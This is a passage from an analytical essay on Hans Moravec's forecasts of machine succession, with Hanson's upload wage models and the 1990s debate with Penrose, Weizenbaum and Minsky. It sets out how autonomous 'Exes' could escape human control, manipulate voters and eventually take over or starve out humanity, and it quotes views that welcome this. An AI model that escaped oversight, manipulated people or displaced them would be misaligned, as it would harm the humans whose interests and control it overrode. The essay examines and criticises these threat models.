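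When the artist Dike Blair asked about this in the early 1990s, Moravec answered that there had to be "a little bit of human collusion". In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec suggested international rules, perhaps under bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank, that would require a robot company to pay taxes to the local population wherever it settled. Governments have since shown that they can limit this kind of competition through similar rules. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent. But in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from much of it, which shows how a powerful country can weaken such an agreement.

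Communities could also tax companies where they sell instead of where they produce. Moravec expected most of the companies' income to come from "choosy human customers", who are harder to move to a tax haven than a factory. But these customers have bargaining power only as long as the voters and the built-in laws can enforce the tax, because the money they spend comes from the companies. If companies pay 100 billion dollars in tax, and people receive it as pensions and spend it on the companies' products, the companies finish the year with the same money and fewer goods, so as a group they have given the goods away. They would be better off if they all stopped paying the tax and traded with one another.

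Moravec expected companies competing for customers to build detailed models of human psychology and to manipulate people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". This is more alarming than he seems to have realised, because the customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes, which would be their biggest expense. A company that could persuade people to want a product could presumably persuade them to want a lower tax rate. The built-in laws could forbid political advertising, but a company that supplied someone's entertainment, medicine and companionship would have many other ways to influence their opinions. People might keep every legal power that Moravec gave them but use it as the companies wished. Writers on the gradual loss of human influence later developed this possibility.

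His examples of happy retirement raise the same doubt. He pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money paid for foreign workers and citizens enjoyed free health care, education and undemanding jobs. These countries are reasonable evidence that people can live contentedly without working hard. But ruling families hold most of the power there, so the examples give little reason to think that people who live on a payment from the state will keep control of the state. Moravec thought only poorer neighbours threatened these countries' stability. Three years before he published the essay, Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and Kuwait's citizens had needed foreign armies to get their country back.

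### How machines would leave human control

Moravec did not rely on any of these weaknesses for the escape of the machines. In his account they get away while the system is working as designed:

1. Robots make ordinary goods so cheaply that companies earn almost nothing from them.
2. To earn enough to pay their taxes, companies must keep inventing new products, so they need more and more research.
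3. Voters put high taxes on large or dangerous facilities on Earth.
4. Companies therefore send small "seed" colonies to asteroids, where they grow into research centres and radio their designs home.
5. Some of the parent companies fail, because they compete with each other and the law lets them die.
6. An abandoned research centre has its own energy, materials and intelligence, and nobody to report to. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

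Moravec called these orphaned companies Exes, short for ex-companies. They would keep their built-in laws at first, but those about customers and taxes would seldom apply on an asteroid, and the Exes would gradually redesign themselves without voters to guide the changes.

Competition, which was supposed to keep companies safe, also causes the failures that can leave machines running on their own. Even rare failures would be enough to produce an Ex. Suppose 100 companies have centres in space, 1 percent of them fail each year, and one failure in ten leaves a centre running on its own. The chance of no Ex appearing in 50 years would then be less than 1 percent.

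Moravec did not discuss a fairly obvious remedy. When a company fails today, its creditors take over its valuable assets, and a working factory on an asteroid would be very valuable. The law could require another company to take over the centre, or require the centre to shut down if it lost contact with its owner. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. These measures would sometimes fail, especially if a centre had changed its own design, but they would make orphaned centres much rarer than ordinary bankruptcies.

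Moravec also planned for some machines to leave with official approval. He expected some people to turn themselves into machines, secretly if the law forbade it, and feared "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. As a compromise, he proposed letting people improve their biology within limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would give up their legal status as a human, along with their vote, income and right to live on Earth. In return, they would get complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a home there. He called these people Exes too.

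This directly addresses the problem of de Garis's Cyborgs, whose presence among ordinary people helps to start a war. But it gives the beings Moravec considered too dangerous for the Earth a grant to start growing elsewhere, which de Garis's Terrans refused to allow.

### Life among the Exes

Moravec expected the Exes to form an ecology in space. Some would defend territory near the Sun or the planets, others would leave for the stars, and some would live as parasites on larger Exes. They would improve themselves more often than they reproduced, so their population would grow mainly because individual Exes became bigger and cleverer. An Ex that did not keep up was "likely to be eaten", and others would reorganise its materials, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. People who became Exes too late would probably be eaten on arrival, unless they had first negotiated good terms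 with an established Ex that wanted to absorb them.

He still expected the Exes to behave fairly decently. Each would have a basic constitution that it seldom changed, and constitutions that worked well would spread, as successful genes do. An immortal being with enough memory to keep track of billions of others would benefit from being honest, because cheats would run out of partners.

This is a good argument for decency among Exes that trade with each other. It is a much weaker argument for decency toward people on Earth, who would have little to offer and no way to punish them. An Ex could disregard people's interests and still have an excellent reputation among other Exes.

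### What happens to the Earth

In his 1993 essay, Moravec described the future Earth as a "garden of earthly delights" for those who stayed behind, and suggested that companies' built-in police duties might expand into a planetary defence. But he expected the space frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy". If Exes outgrew the Earth's defenders by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, their advantage would grow a thousandfold in about 69 years.

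Two years later, he told Platt that he expected Exes to turn all the material near them into machines and use all the available solar energy. They would seldom fight, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Instead they would compete by thinking, and rebuild themselves on ever smaller scales, until the whole region became a dense mass of computation expanding towards the Earth. It would eventually want the planet for its own purposes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

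Up to this point, the process is succession, because the machines multiply and improve without taking anything that people are using. But the people on Earth own their planet and presumably would not sell it, so if Exes took it, even painlessly, that would be conquest. Moravec had shown how machines could become overwhelmingly powerful through growth, taxes and bankruptcies, but his account still requires force to remove the people.

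Exes might not have much reason to use force. The Earth contains about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets. If Exes had already used all the other planets and were growing at 35 percent a year, the rate used earlier, the Earth would give them material for about two more days of growth, so they would lose little by leaving it alone. But a single Ex that took the Earth would gain something its rivals did not have, so people would depend on those rivals to prevent it.

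People could also die without being attacked. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But if Exes used all the available solar energy, some of their collectors would orbit between the Earth and the Sun, and the planet would go dark and freeze, even if nobody wanted to take it over. This scenario is much closer to competition for resources than an attack would be, and the outcome depends on whether people have a right to sunlight that anyone would respect.

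Moravec was untroubled because he expected the machines to be curious about their origins and to recreate human civilisation many times over inside their computers. Blair printed the interview with a passage from the book Moravec was then writing, in which the expanding machines absorb whole biospheres whose inhabitants carry on, "oblivious to their new status as simulations". This comfort depends on his old claim that a perfect copy of a person is as good as the original, and on the machines staying curious, although he expected them to discard whatever was less useful than its alternatives.

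By 1998 Moravec promised people less. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that "tame" machines would protect and support people "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He compared this to elderly parents being looked after by their children, and wrote that humanity could probably arrange a comfortable retirement "before we fade away". The taxes and built-in laws were therefore meant to make the early stages of succession pleasant, not to prevent it.

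### The timetable in 2026

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) expected factory vehicles that could find their own way by about 2000, small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and universal robots by 2010. He thought this schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

Moravec was right about robot vacuum cleaners. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, and manufacturers now sell about 20 million household robots a year, most of them for cleaning. Mobile robots at work have also multiplied. In 1999 Moravec counted "a paltry 10,000" worldwide, and in 2025 Amazon announced that it had put its millionth robot to work. Most of Amazon's robots carry shelves and packages around its warehouses. Even counting only Amazon, that is a hundredfold increase in 26 years, or a doubling about every four years.

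The number of factory robots has grown more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million at the end of 2024, up from roughly 750,000 in 1999, so the number has doubled every nine or ten years. There is now about one factory robot for every 1,700 people. At the same pace, they would take about a century to equal today's human population.

Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be a universal robot, which people could program for almost any simple chore, but no such machine yet works reliably in an ordinary home. Humanoid robots still do most of their chores in places their makers have prepared. When the company 1X began taking orders for a 20,000-dollar household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have staff operate the robot remotely for chores the robot had not learned. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids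 that year.

Computing hardware improved on schedule, so it does not explain the delay. In 2025 a graphics card that could do 100 trillion calculations a second went on sale for about 2,000 dollars, or close to 1,000 dollars in 1998 money. Some humanoids now carry computers at least that fast, though these computers do much of their work with less precise arithmetic. These robots have human-level computing power on Moravec's scale, but they have trouble with chores he expected of reptile-level machines.

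In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec had written that if he was wrong to expect ability to follow from computing power, robots would still lack some skills when their computers matched a whole brain. Cheap computing has clearly not been enough by itself, but it is too early to conclude that he was wrong. Engineers have had such computers for only a few years, and robots have far less experience to learn from than programs that learn from text.

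Reasoning has advanced much faster. In 1998 Moravec could point to a computer that had found a proof mathematicians had sought for half a century. By the end of 2026, AI was solving research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Moravec had predicted that in 2025 factory supercomputers would accept complicated goals and turn them into programs. Something like this has happened throughout the software industry, where programmers often describe what they want and AI writes the code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

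Moravec had expected reasoning programs to become "quite superhuman" by the 2030s, which was too cautious. He thought research on reasoning had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem, and that robots would have to supply the common sense by learning how the physical world works. Instead, today's AI learned most of what it knows from text, before robots could tidy a kitchen.

In a review of *Robot* in *Progress in Robotics*, Case (2000) described Moravec's workforce as a triangle, with robots entering the low-paid jobs at the bottom and pushing people upwards until they left through the top. In 2026 AI can do more of a programmer's job than a cleaner's, which changes the order of events in Moravec's economy. A company might automate its management and research while it still needed people for physical work. The difficulty of building laws into a company's motives would then arise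 long before anyone could send a self-sufficient colony to an asteroid. The remaining workers could also go on strike, a source of power that Moravec assumed people would already have lost.

Moravec's date for the end of human work, about 2040, is still possible. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, and a robot that runs day and night works about four times as many hours as a person, so roughly 900 million universal robots could replace them. The number of robots would have to double about every 11 months for 15 years to reach that total from the 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025. That is close to the yearly doubling that the NASA team assumed for its lunar factory and Binder calculated for an automated economy. But the doubling would have to begin now, and current robots cannot yet do the work.

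## Wages and prices when machines multiply, 1994 to 2001

Moravec's story of the Exes ends with machines taking the Earth, but in *Robot* he also described how people could die out without anyone taking anything from them by force. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who could no longer buy what they needed to live would be "squeezed out of existence", much as some animal species vanish when stronger competitors arrive. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a much wider audience in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000).

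Moravec expected taxes and pensions to delay this for some time, but he gave no figures for how far prices would rise or wages would fall.

### Bidding for land

Growing one person's food takes roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland. American farmers pay about 400 dollars a year to rent an average hectare, so land adds about 80 dollars to the cost of that person's food each year. Suppose companies run by machines want the same fields for solar panels and computers, and offer 50,000 dollars a hectare each year. Farmers who can't match the offer lose their leases, less food reaches the shops, and its price rises until using the land to grow food earns as much as using it to run machines. The land for one person's food then costs 10,000 dollars a year. People who can't pay that go hungry, even though the machines have acted legally and without intending harm.

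The machines could probably afford to bid more for land than people could. A solar farm on a fifth of a hectare produces about 15 kilowatts on average, enough to run some 30 humanoid robots day and night. The same land under wheat feeds one person, who works perhaps eight hours a day. The gap is wide, though the comparison leaves out the cost of the panels and the robots, and people might learn to make food on much less land.

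In 1993 Moravec had worried about the opposite problem, a collapse in the price of basic goods. Both could happen together, since anything robots can make more of would get cheaper, while the land and energy they need, which they cannot easily multiply, would get more expensive. Even a family that owned ten robots might then struggle to buy bread.

### What happens to pay when workers can be copied

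Whether people could keep up with such prices depends partly on what they earn, which depends on how much it costs to produce another worker. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson worked this out for uploads, which are human brains copied into computers. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research, and he thought engineers might create uploads before anyone could write human-level software. Much of his reasoning applies to any worker that a company can duplicate.

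He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its fees. As long as fees are higher than a copy needs, another copy is worth making, but each one adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes fees down. Copying stops when fees reach the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept. By then there are more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

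As a made-up example, suppose the computer that runs a copy costs 10,000 dollars and lasts five years, the interest rate is 10 percent, and power and repairs cost 2,000 dollars a year. The copy must then earn about 4,600 dollars a year to cover its costs, or about 80 cents an hour if it works 16 hours every day.

Hanson argued that wages would fall even if most uploads refused to live like this, as long as a few were willing, enough that they couldn't conspire to keep fees high. He also thought attitudes would change through selection. People who valued life even when it was hard would make the most copies, and investors would seek them out because they were the most likely to repay their loans.

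Hanson expected uploads who copied themselves recklessly to multiply for a while and then lose ground to those who invested more carefully. Selection would therefore remove luxuries but keep whatever made workers productive, so the copies would not become as poor as possible. In a passage that *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes, he expected the typical copy to earn close to subsistence, while an upload who made few copies might turn its savings into "fabulous wealth".

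People with bodies have a much higher subsistence wage than copies do. Nobody can eat and pay rent in a rich country on 80 cents an hour, and a copy's costs fall whenever computers get cheaper. Hanson expected janitors to be safe from this competition for longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

### A growth model with machine workers

Hanson turned this idea into mathematics in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he wrote in 1998 and revised in 2001. His simplest model has one equation for output:

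Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is economic output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, K is capital such as factories and training, and M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.25, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent, and competing employers pay workers a quarter of output.

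Human-level machines enter the model as labour, so that L = H + U, where H is the number of human workers and U the number of machine workers. Hanson assumed that the human population, general technology and the price of computers all change at steady rates, that interest rates stay constant, and that investors buy whatever earns the most. A computer loses value while its owner is using it, so it has to earn more than ordinary interest:

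yearly earnings of a computer = its price × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)

At first a machine worker costs more than a person would earn, so nobody builds one. Wages equal α × Y/H, so they rise with output per person, as they have for two centuries. When computers become cheap enough, investors build machine workers until a machine earns the same in a human job as it would in any other use. From then on, human wages also follow the second equation. If the price of computers halves every two years, wages do too.

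The effect on growth comes from a third equation:

growth of output = (growth of A + α × human population growth + γ × rate at which computer prices fall) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a rate of about 35 percent a year. Once machines can do human jobs, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, because the number of workers then depends on factories rather than births. The first two rows of the table give Hanson's results, and the other two follow from his equations.

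| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time of output | 16 years | 18 months |
| Human wages | Rise 2.8% a year | Halve every two years |
| Number of machine workers | None | Doubles every 10 months |

Hanson called these estimates conservative, but several of his assumptions favor faster growth. He assumed that new machines start work as soon as someone orders them and never wear out. He also assumed that the price of a machine worker falls as fast as a computer's, which might be true of software but has never been true of motors, gears and batteries. Hanson mentioned a separate projection from past growth, which he warned was very uncertain. Its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which has not happened yet.

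One variant of the model, in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, already looks wrong. In this variant, handing less than 4 percent of human work to machines cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Computers have probably taken over more work than that since 1998, but world growth has not risen sharply. Hanson preferred the version with fixed rates.

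The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.77. He needed a total below one to keep growth steady, but he did not say who receives the other 23 percent of output. The obvious candidates are the owners of land, minerals and other resources in fixed supply. If they receive it, their rents grow as fast as the economy. After ten years of growth at 45 percent, rents would be 90 times higher and wages 32 times lower, so an hour's pay would rent about one 2,900th as much land as before. Moravec's rising prices and Hanson's falling wages would then come from the same process.

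### Why wages could rise before they fall

Machines in this simple model become able to do every human job at once. Hanson also built a version in which they take jobs one at a time, beginning with those where people have the smallest advantage. If machines do a share b of all jobs, people crowd into the rest, and

human wage = a constant × (1 − b) × output per person.

A machine that takes over a job makes the remaining jobs more valuable, because jobs depend on one another. For example, a builder can put up more houses when architects are cheap and fast. But the machine also leaves fewer jobs for people to share. Early on, the increase in value easily outweighs the loss of jobs. When machines do a quarter of the jobs, wages are higher than they would be without machines as long as output per person is more than a third higher. When machines do 90 percent of the jobs, output per person has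 to be more than ten times as high, and at 99 percent, more than a hundred times.

Hanson worked through a case in which people's advantage over machines is three times as great in the job three-quarters of the way up the scale as in the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but by his formula wages fall by a quarter. The model also predicts that wages rise for many years before they fall, so it is consistent with the long record of rising wages usually cited as evidence that automation is good for workers.

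Wages need not collapse if some jobs always remain in which people are vastly better than machines. They could also recover if customers insist on being served by people, for instance because it confers status. If 5 percent of output always went to workers in such jobs, then by Hanson's numbers wages would halve over about two years, return to their starting level after four and a half, and then grow by roughly 30 percent a year. But the customers would need money from somewhere other than wages, so this recovery depends on people who own capital choosing to spend it on other people.

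### The reply from comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people can always find work alongside better workers. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a manager who types faster than her secretary should still hire the secretary, because her time is worth more in management. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, applied this to automation in 1965. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* summarises his view that people and machines can both be fully employed however productive each is. In a 1960 essay quoted in Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), Simon wrote that people had kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in using their legs to carry these abilities over rough ground.

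Under comparative advantage, everyone can have a job and still earn too little to live on, because the cost of robots determines what people earn. In an invented example, an hour of robot work costs 2 dollars. In that hour the robot can do as much cleaning as a person does in four hours, or as much bookkeeping as a person does in 40. The robot is better at both jobs, but people are less far behind at cleaning, so comparative advantage has people clean and robots keep the books. Since 2 dollars buys four hours' worth of cleaning from a robot, no employer will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to clean, or more than 5 cents an hour for bookkeeping. Everyone who wants a job has one, and both sides gain from the trade, but a worker who needs a dollar an hour to live earns at most half of that.

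Simon had a second argument, this time about wages. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets it out in one equation. If making a dollar's worth of goods takes a hours of labour and b dollars of capital, the wage is w and the interest rate is r, then

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1.

A better method lowers costs, so firms expand and compete for labour and capital. Savers will supply more capital at the usual interest rate, but the supply of workers is fixed, so the gains go to wages. Simon thought technology could lower wages only by making capital so scarce that interest rates rose sharply. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning rediscovered the result in a more general form in 2019. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll replied that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo could overturn it by assuming that savers supply extra capital only at a higher interest rate.

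Human-level machines break it too, because they are workers that somebody can manufacture. Suppose that making a dollar's worth of goods takes half an hour of labour (a) and 50 cents of capital (b), and that interest is 10 percent, so the wage is 90 cents an hour. Then someone invents a method that needs 80 cents of capital and no labour. At 10 percent interest the new method costs only 88 cents, so firms borrow to expand until the interest rate reaches 25 percent. Employers who still use people must then pay more for capital and can afford a wage of only 75 cents. If the new method needed just 60 cents of capital, the wage would fall to 33 cents. Ordinarily more saving would bring interest rates back down, because extra machinery is less useful without extra workers to run it, but capital that needs no workers does not have this limit.

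The economist Robert Heilbroner objected that automation would cause trouble in the long run. Simon replied in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that he was concerned with his own generation and his children's. He was right about that period. American unemployment was below 4 percent when he wrote, and it has often been that low since.

### When robots are scarce

The 50-cent wage assumes that employers can rent as many robots as they like. Suppose a town wants 10,000 hours of cleaning a day and will pay up to 10 dollars for each. Its robots can work 1,000 hours a day and do as much cleaning in that time as people would in 4,000. Its people are willing to work at most 6,000 hours. The town needs all of those hours, so wages can rise to 10 dollars an hour. A robot then rents for 40 dollars an hour, 20 times what it costs to provide.

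That profit is a powerful reason to build robots. If their number doubles every year, they can do all the town's cleaning after 16 months, and the wage drops to 50 cents. Human pay is safe only while something prevents factories from meeting demand, which is why the doubling times of Binder and the NASA team matter so much to workers. A shortage of chips could protect wages for years. (In Simon's equation scarce capital hurts workers, because there it means the tools they use. Here the scarce capital is their competition.)

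A permanent shortage helps workers less if they also need the scarce resource. Suppose energy accounts for 50 cents of the robot-hour, land and energy account for 40 cents of the worker's dollar of subsistence, and both become ten times as expensive. The robot-hour would then cost 6.50 dollars, so a human hour could earn about 1.63. But subsistence would cost 4.60, leaving the worker worse off than before. People gain from a shortage only if they use less of the scarce resource than a robot doing the same work, and on the earlier figures for land they use far more.

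### Wages in current models

Economists have returned to this problem since 2024, mostly with models that resemble Hanson's. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into tasks of increasing complexity that machines gradually become able to do. Automation lowers wages by freeing workers to compete for the remaining tasks, while investment raises wages by making those workers more productive. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Scarce resources that nobody can produce make the fall worse.

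Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough processing power, and that the supply of processing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do all the work that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some less essential jobs, but they earn no more than the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. Since output grows with computing power while wages level off, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages don't have to fall below subsistence, but whether they do depends on how much computing power it takes to do a person's work.

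A 2,000-dollar graphics card now matches Moravec's last estimate of the brain's computing power. If the card lasts five years and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, buying and running it costs about 12 cents an hour, including interest. That would be the most a person could earn at a desk once software could use the card as well as a brain uses its neurons. But if matching a person took a thousand times more computing, the limit would be about 120 dollars an hour, and it would affect few workers until computing got much cheaper.

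Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in January 2025, placed more emphasis on land and other resources that grow slowly or not at all. He argued that wages could fall below subsistence if machine workers multiplied much faster than these resources, although new technology might prevent this by making labour more productive. He and Restrepo both expect labour to become a minor source of income. They disagree mainly about what would be scarce, and therefore about whether a small wage would be enough to live on.

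### Why people are not horses

Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel prize for the kind of input-output analysis that Binder uses, thought machines might replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. He made the comparison in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He wrote that farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats, just as workers can delay automation by accepting lower pay. This can only delay the change, because a horse has to eat something and tractors can keep improving.

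Horses also show that a long record of full employment can be misleading. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that the internal combustion engine, unlike canals and railways, eventually displaced horses from nearly every productive role. By 1960 only three million were left. Comparative advantage applied to horses throughout, in that there was always some cart a horse could pull, but the work was no longer worth the price of the feed.

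The comparison with horses fails because horses owned nothing, and their owners decided whether to keep feeding them. If the rent on cropland rises to 50,000 dollars a hectare, a woman who owns the fifth of a hectare that feeds her can go on farming it or lease it out for 10,000 dollars a year. The higher rent makes her richer, but it ruins a man who rents the same amount of land and lives on his wages. In Hanson's model, too, people who keep a fixed share of the world's capital can consume more and more while wages collapse.

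But the share has to be large enough at the start. Savings of 1,000 dollars that grew with Hanson's economy would be worth 90,000 dollars after ten years, but if rents had risen as fast, the money would pay for no more land than before. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of any society has generally owned little more than 5 percent of the society's wealth. Most people's biggest asset by far is their ability to work, which loses its value.

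In 1994, Hanson advised people to save more and to diversify, perhaps by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares. Such a sale would work only before investors foresaw the collapse in wages, since nobody would pay much for a claim on them after that. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2000) argued that some redistribution would leave everyone better off with uploads than without them. That is very likely true, given how much output grows, but it doesn't mean anyone would carry out the redistribution. He had admitted in the earlier essay that political systems often miss such bargains.

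Voters could insist on income from something other than work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that Leontief had missed important differences between people and horses, such as the vote, but he had already mentioned it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979): "But human beings are not horses; they can reason ..." In 1983 he added that if horses had been able to join a political party, 20 million of them might have ended up in pasture at public expense. Alaskans voted two to one to set up a fund for part of the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. That is far too little to live on, but it shows that voters can claim such income.

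Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can also revolt, which Moravec's passage does not account for. Hungry people usually don't accept going without food just because they can't afford it. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, soldiers escorted grain past people who could not afford it. Prices alone could drive humanity extinct only if someone protected the machines' property from billions of desperate people, and those guards would be either people who still had enough to eat or machines prepared to use force.

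Hanson also considered the opposite danger, that uploads would seize ordinary people's property. He thought this unlikely if both groups lived and traded under the same laws. He compared it to short people plotting to kill tall people, since the plotters would have to wonder which group would be next. The comparison works best while uploads still need ordinary people as partners, customers or friends. Ordinary people who live only on rents and dividends would rely on the law long after they had stopped being useful to the economy.

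Votes also help people most in countries that have something to tax. Leontief predicted that industries which had moved abroad for cheap labour would return to rich countries as wages became a smaller part of their costs. A garment worker in Bangladesh could then lose her job to a robot in Ohio and have no vote on what happens to the robot's earnings.

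## The dispute over Moravec's forecast, 1990 to 2000

Hanson and Moravec disagreed about when people would become poor, but both assumed it would matter if they did. Other readers of Moravec asked whether anything would be lost if people disappeared and machines carried on. They also questioned his comparison between people and animal species that had met stronger rivals. By 2000 these disputes had become part of a public argument about whether to build such machines.

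### Penrose and machines that feel nothing

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He complained that Moravec took it for granted that thinking is computation and never told readers that this was controversial. Penrose described three positions:

1. The brain is a computer, and any machine that runs the right computation is conscious, even one built from cogs and wheels.
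2. A computer could imitate everything the brain does but would have no experiences. The philosopher John Searle held this view.
3. The brain does something that no computation can imitate, so computers will never really understand anything. Penrose held this view himself.

He conceded that if the first position is right, people will eventually have to face something like Moravec's future. If the third is right, computers will remain tools. The second worried him most, because machines could then take over without being conscious, leaving the Earth's conscious beings "ruled by insentient robots".

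The economics of succession would be the same whether or not the machines had experiences. Employers pay for work, so a machine that felt nothing would be just as cheap as one that had experiences, and would multiply just as fast.

Penrose based his own position on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so they must be doing more than following rules. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and that people make mistakes about consistency.

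The third position has done badly as a forecast. AI now solves research problems in mathematics, the subject Penrose relied on most. He could still say that these machines don't understand their own proofs. But if they can prove theorems without understanding them, they can probably do most other work that way too, which would make the future he called dismal possible again.

Moravec thought the question of machine consciousness would resolve itself. He told Platt that engineers could program a robot to act as if it were conscious and to say that it was, and that nobody could then prove otherwise. In Searle's well-known reply to this kind of reasoning, a person follows written rules to hold a conversation in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, called the argument "hoary" and blamed it on intuitions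 from traditional philosophy that the new sciences of mind contradicted.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field of AI and MIT's AI laboratory, was even less patient. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) wrote that philosophers who deny that machines can have feelings always assume what they set out to prove, "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls Minsky telling him in 1993 that consciousness was "trivial", a low-grade system for keeping records, and that by this standard some computer programs were already more conscious than people.

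If consciousness has no detectable properties, though, Minsky couldn't detect it in a robot either. Being polite to a robot in case it has feelings does very little harm if it has none. But if people let robots replace them on the assumption that robots have feelings, and they don't, all experience on Earth could end.

Penrose called Moravec's operation for moving a mind into a computer "horrific". Moravec relied on the patient to notice if anything went wrong, but Penrose thought a patient might well be unable to tell when a small part of the brain had stopped working. As the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient would remain to notice what was missing, so awareness could fade away even if the patient reported at every step that nothing had changed.

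### Whether robots would be our children

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist whose family had fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, made the harshest attack. According to Platt, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt did not report Weizenbaum's reasons, but Weizenbaum had argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that thinking of people as machines makes it easier to treat them as objects.

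The comparison with Hitler is unfair to Moravec, who did not want anyone killed and proposed generous pensions for everyone. Weizenbaum's older worry applies better to him. When Platt visited, Moravec was writing a book in which he referred to "Earth's small-minded biological natives", and readers who came to think of people that way might care less about protecting them.

Moravec denied that he was predicting humanity's demise. He told Platt that robots would continue humanity, and would no more make it extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct. Minsky agreed, and ended his essay by writing that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He saw no point in talking about "us" and "them", because he expected people to replace their worn-out parts one at a time, eventually including every part of the brain. Minsky called Horgan a racist for objecting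 that science done by machines would not be human science.

Minsky's proposal leaves nobody behind only if everyone adopts it. People who kept their biological brains would still share the world with much faster minds, and the difference between "us" and "them" would matter a great deal in their daily lives.

Both men were also making a claim about what is worth preserving. Minsky thought traditional ethics paid too much attention to individuals, and wanted it to consider whole cultures, which he called "super-persons", and the sciences too. If the growth of knowledge matters most, machines could be excellent heirs. But few people would think they had survived because a record of what they knew had been kept. Minsky cited experiments suggesting that people learn at most about two bits a second. At that rate, someone who studied twelve hours a day for a century would learn about three billion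 bits, which would fit on a compact disc.

Another reason for Moravec's calm was his belief that machines could one day work out the past from the present in enough detail to bring the dead back. Penrose called this "a total misconception", arguing that nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough to run the laws of physics backwards, however powerful the computer.

### What the children would inherit

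The comparison with children is comforting mainly because children usually come to care about some of the same things as their parents. Moravec expected this of robots because people would write their first programs and teach them everything they knew. Part of this has since happened, as AI learns from an enormous amount of human writing. But a machine can know what people value without valuing it. Human children also inherit a capacity for affection, fear and pain, which their parents don't have to design.

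Moravec's own account gives reason to doubt that human values would last. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected Exes that had once been human to stay decent, asking, "Why choose to become a psychopath?" But he also wrote that Darwinian selection would be "the final arbiter". In that case, human values would last only where they helped machines survive, and concern for people on Earth probably would not.

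Small losses could also add up. If each redesign kept 99 percent of what people had cared about, 37 percent would be left after 100 redesigns and less than 1 percent after 500. A machine could preserve much more by checking each new version against the original, but only if it kept the goal of doing so.

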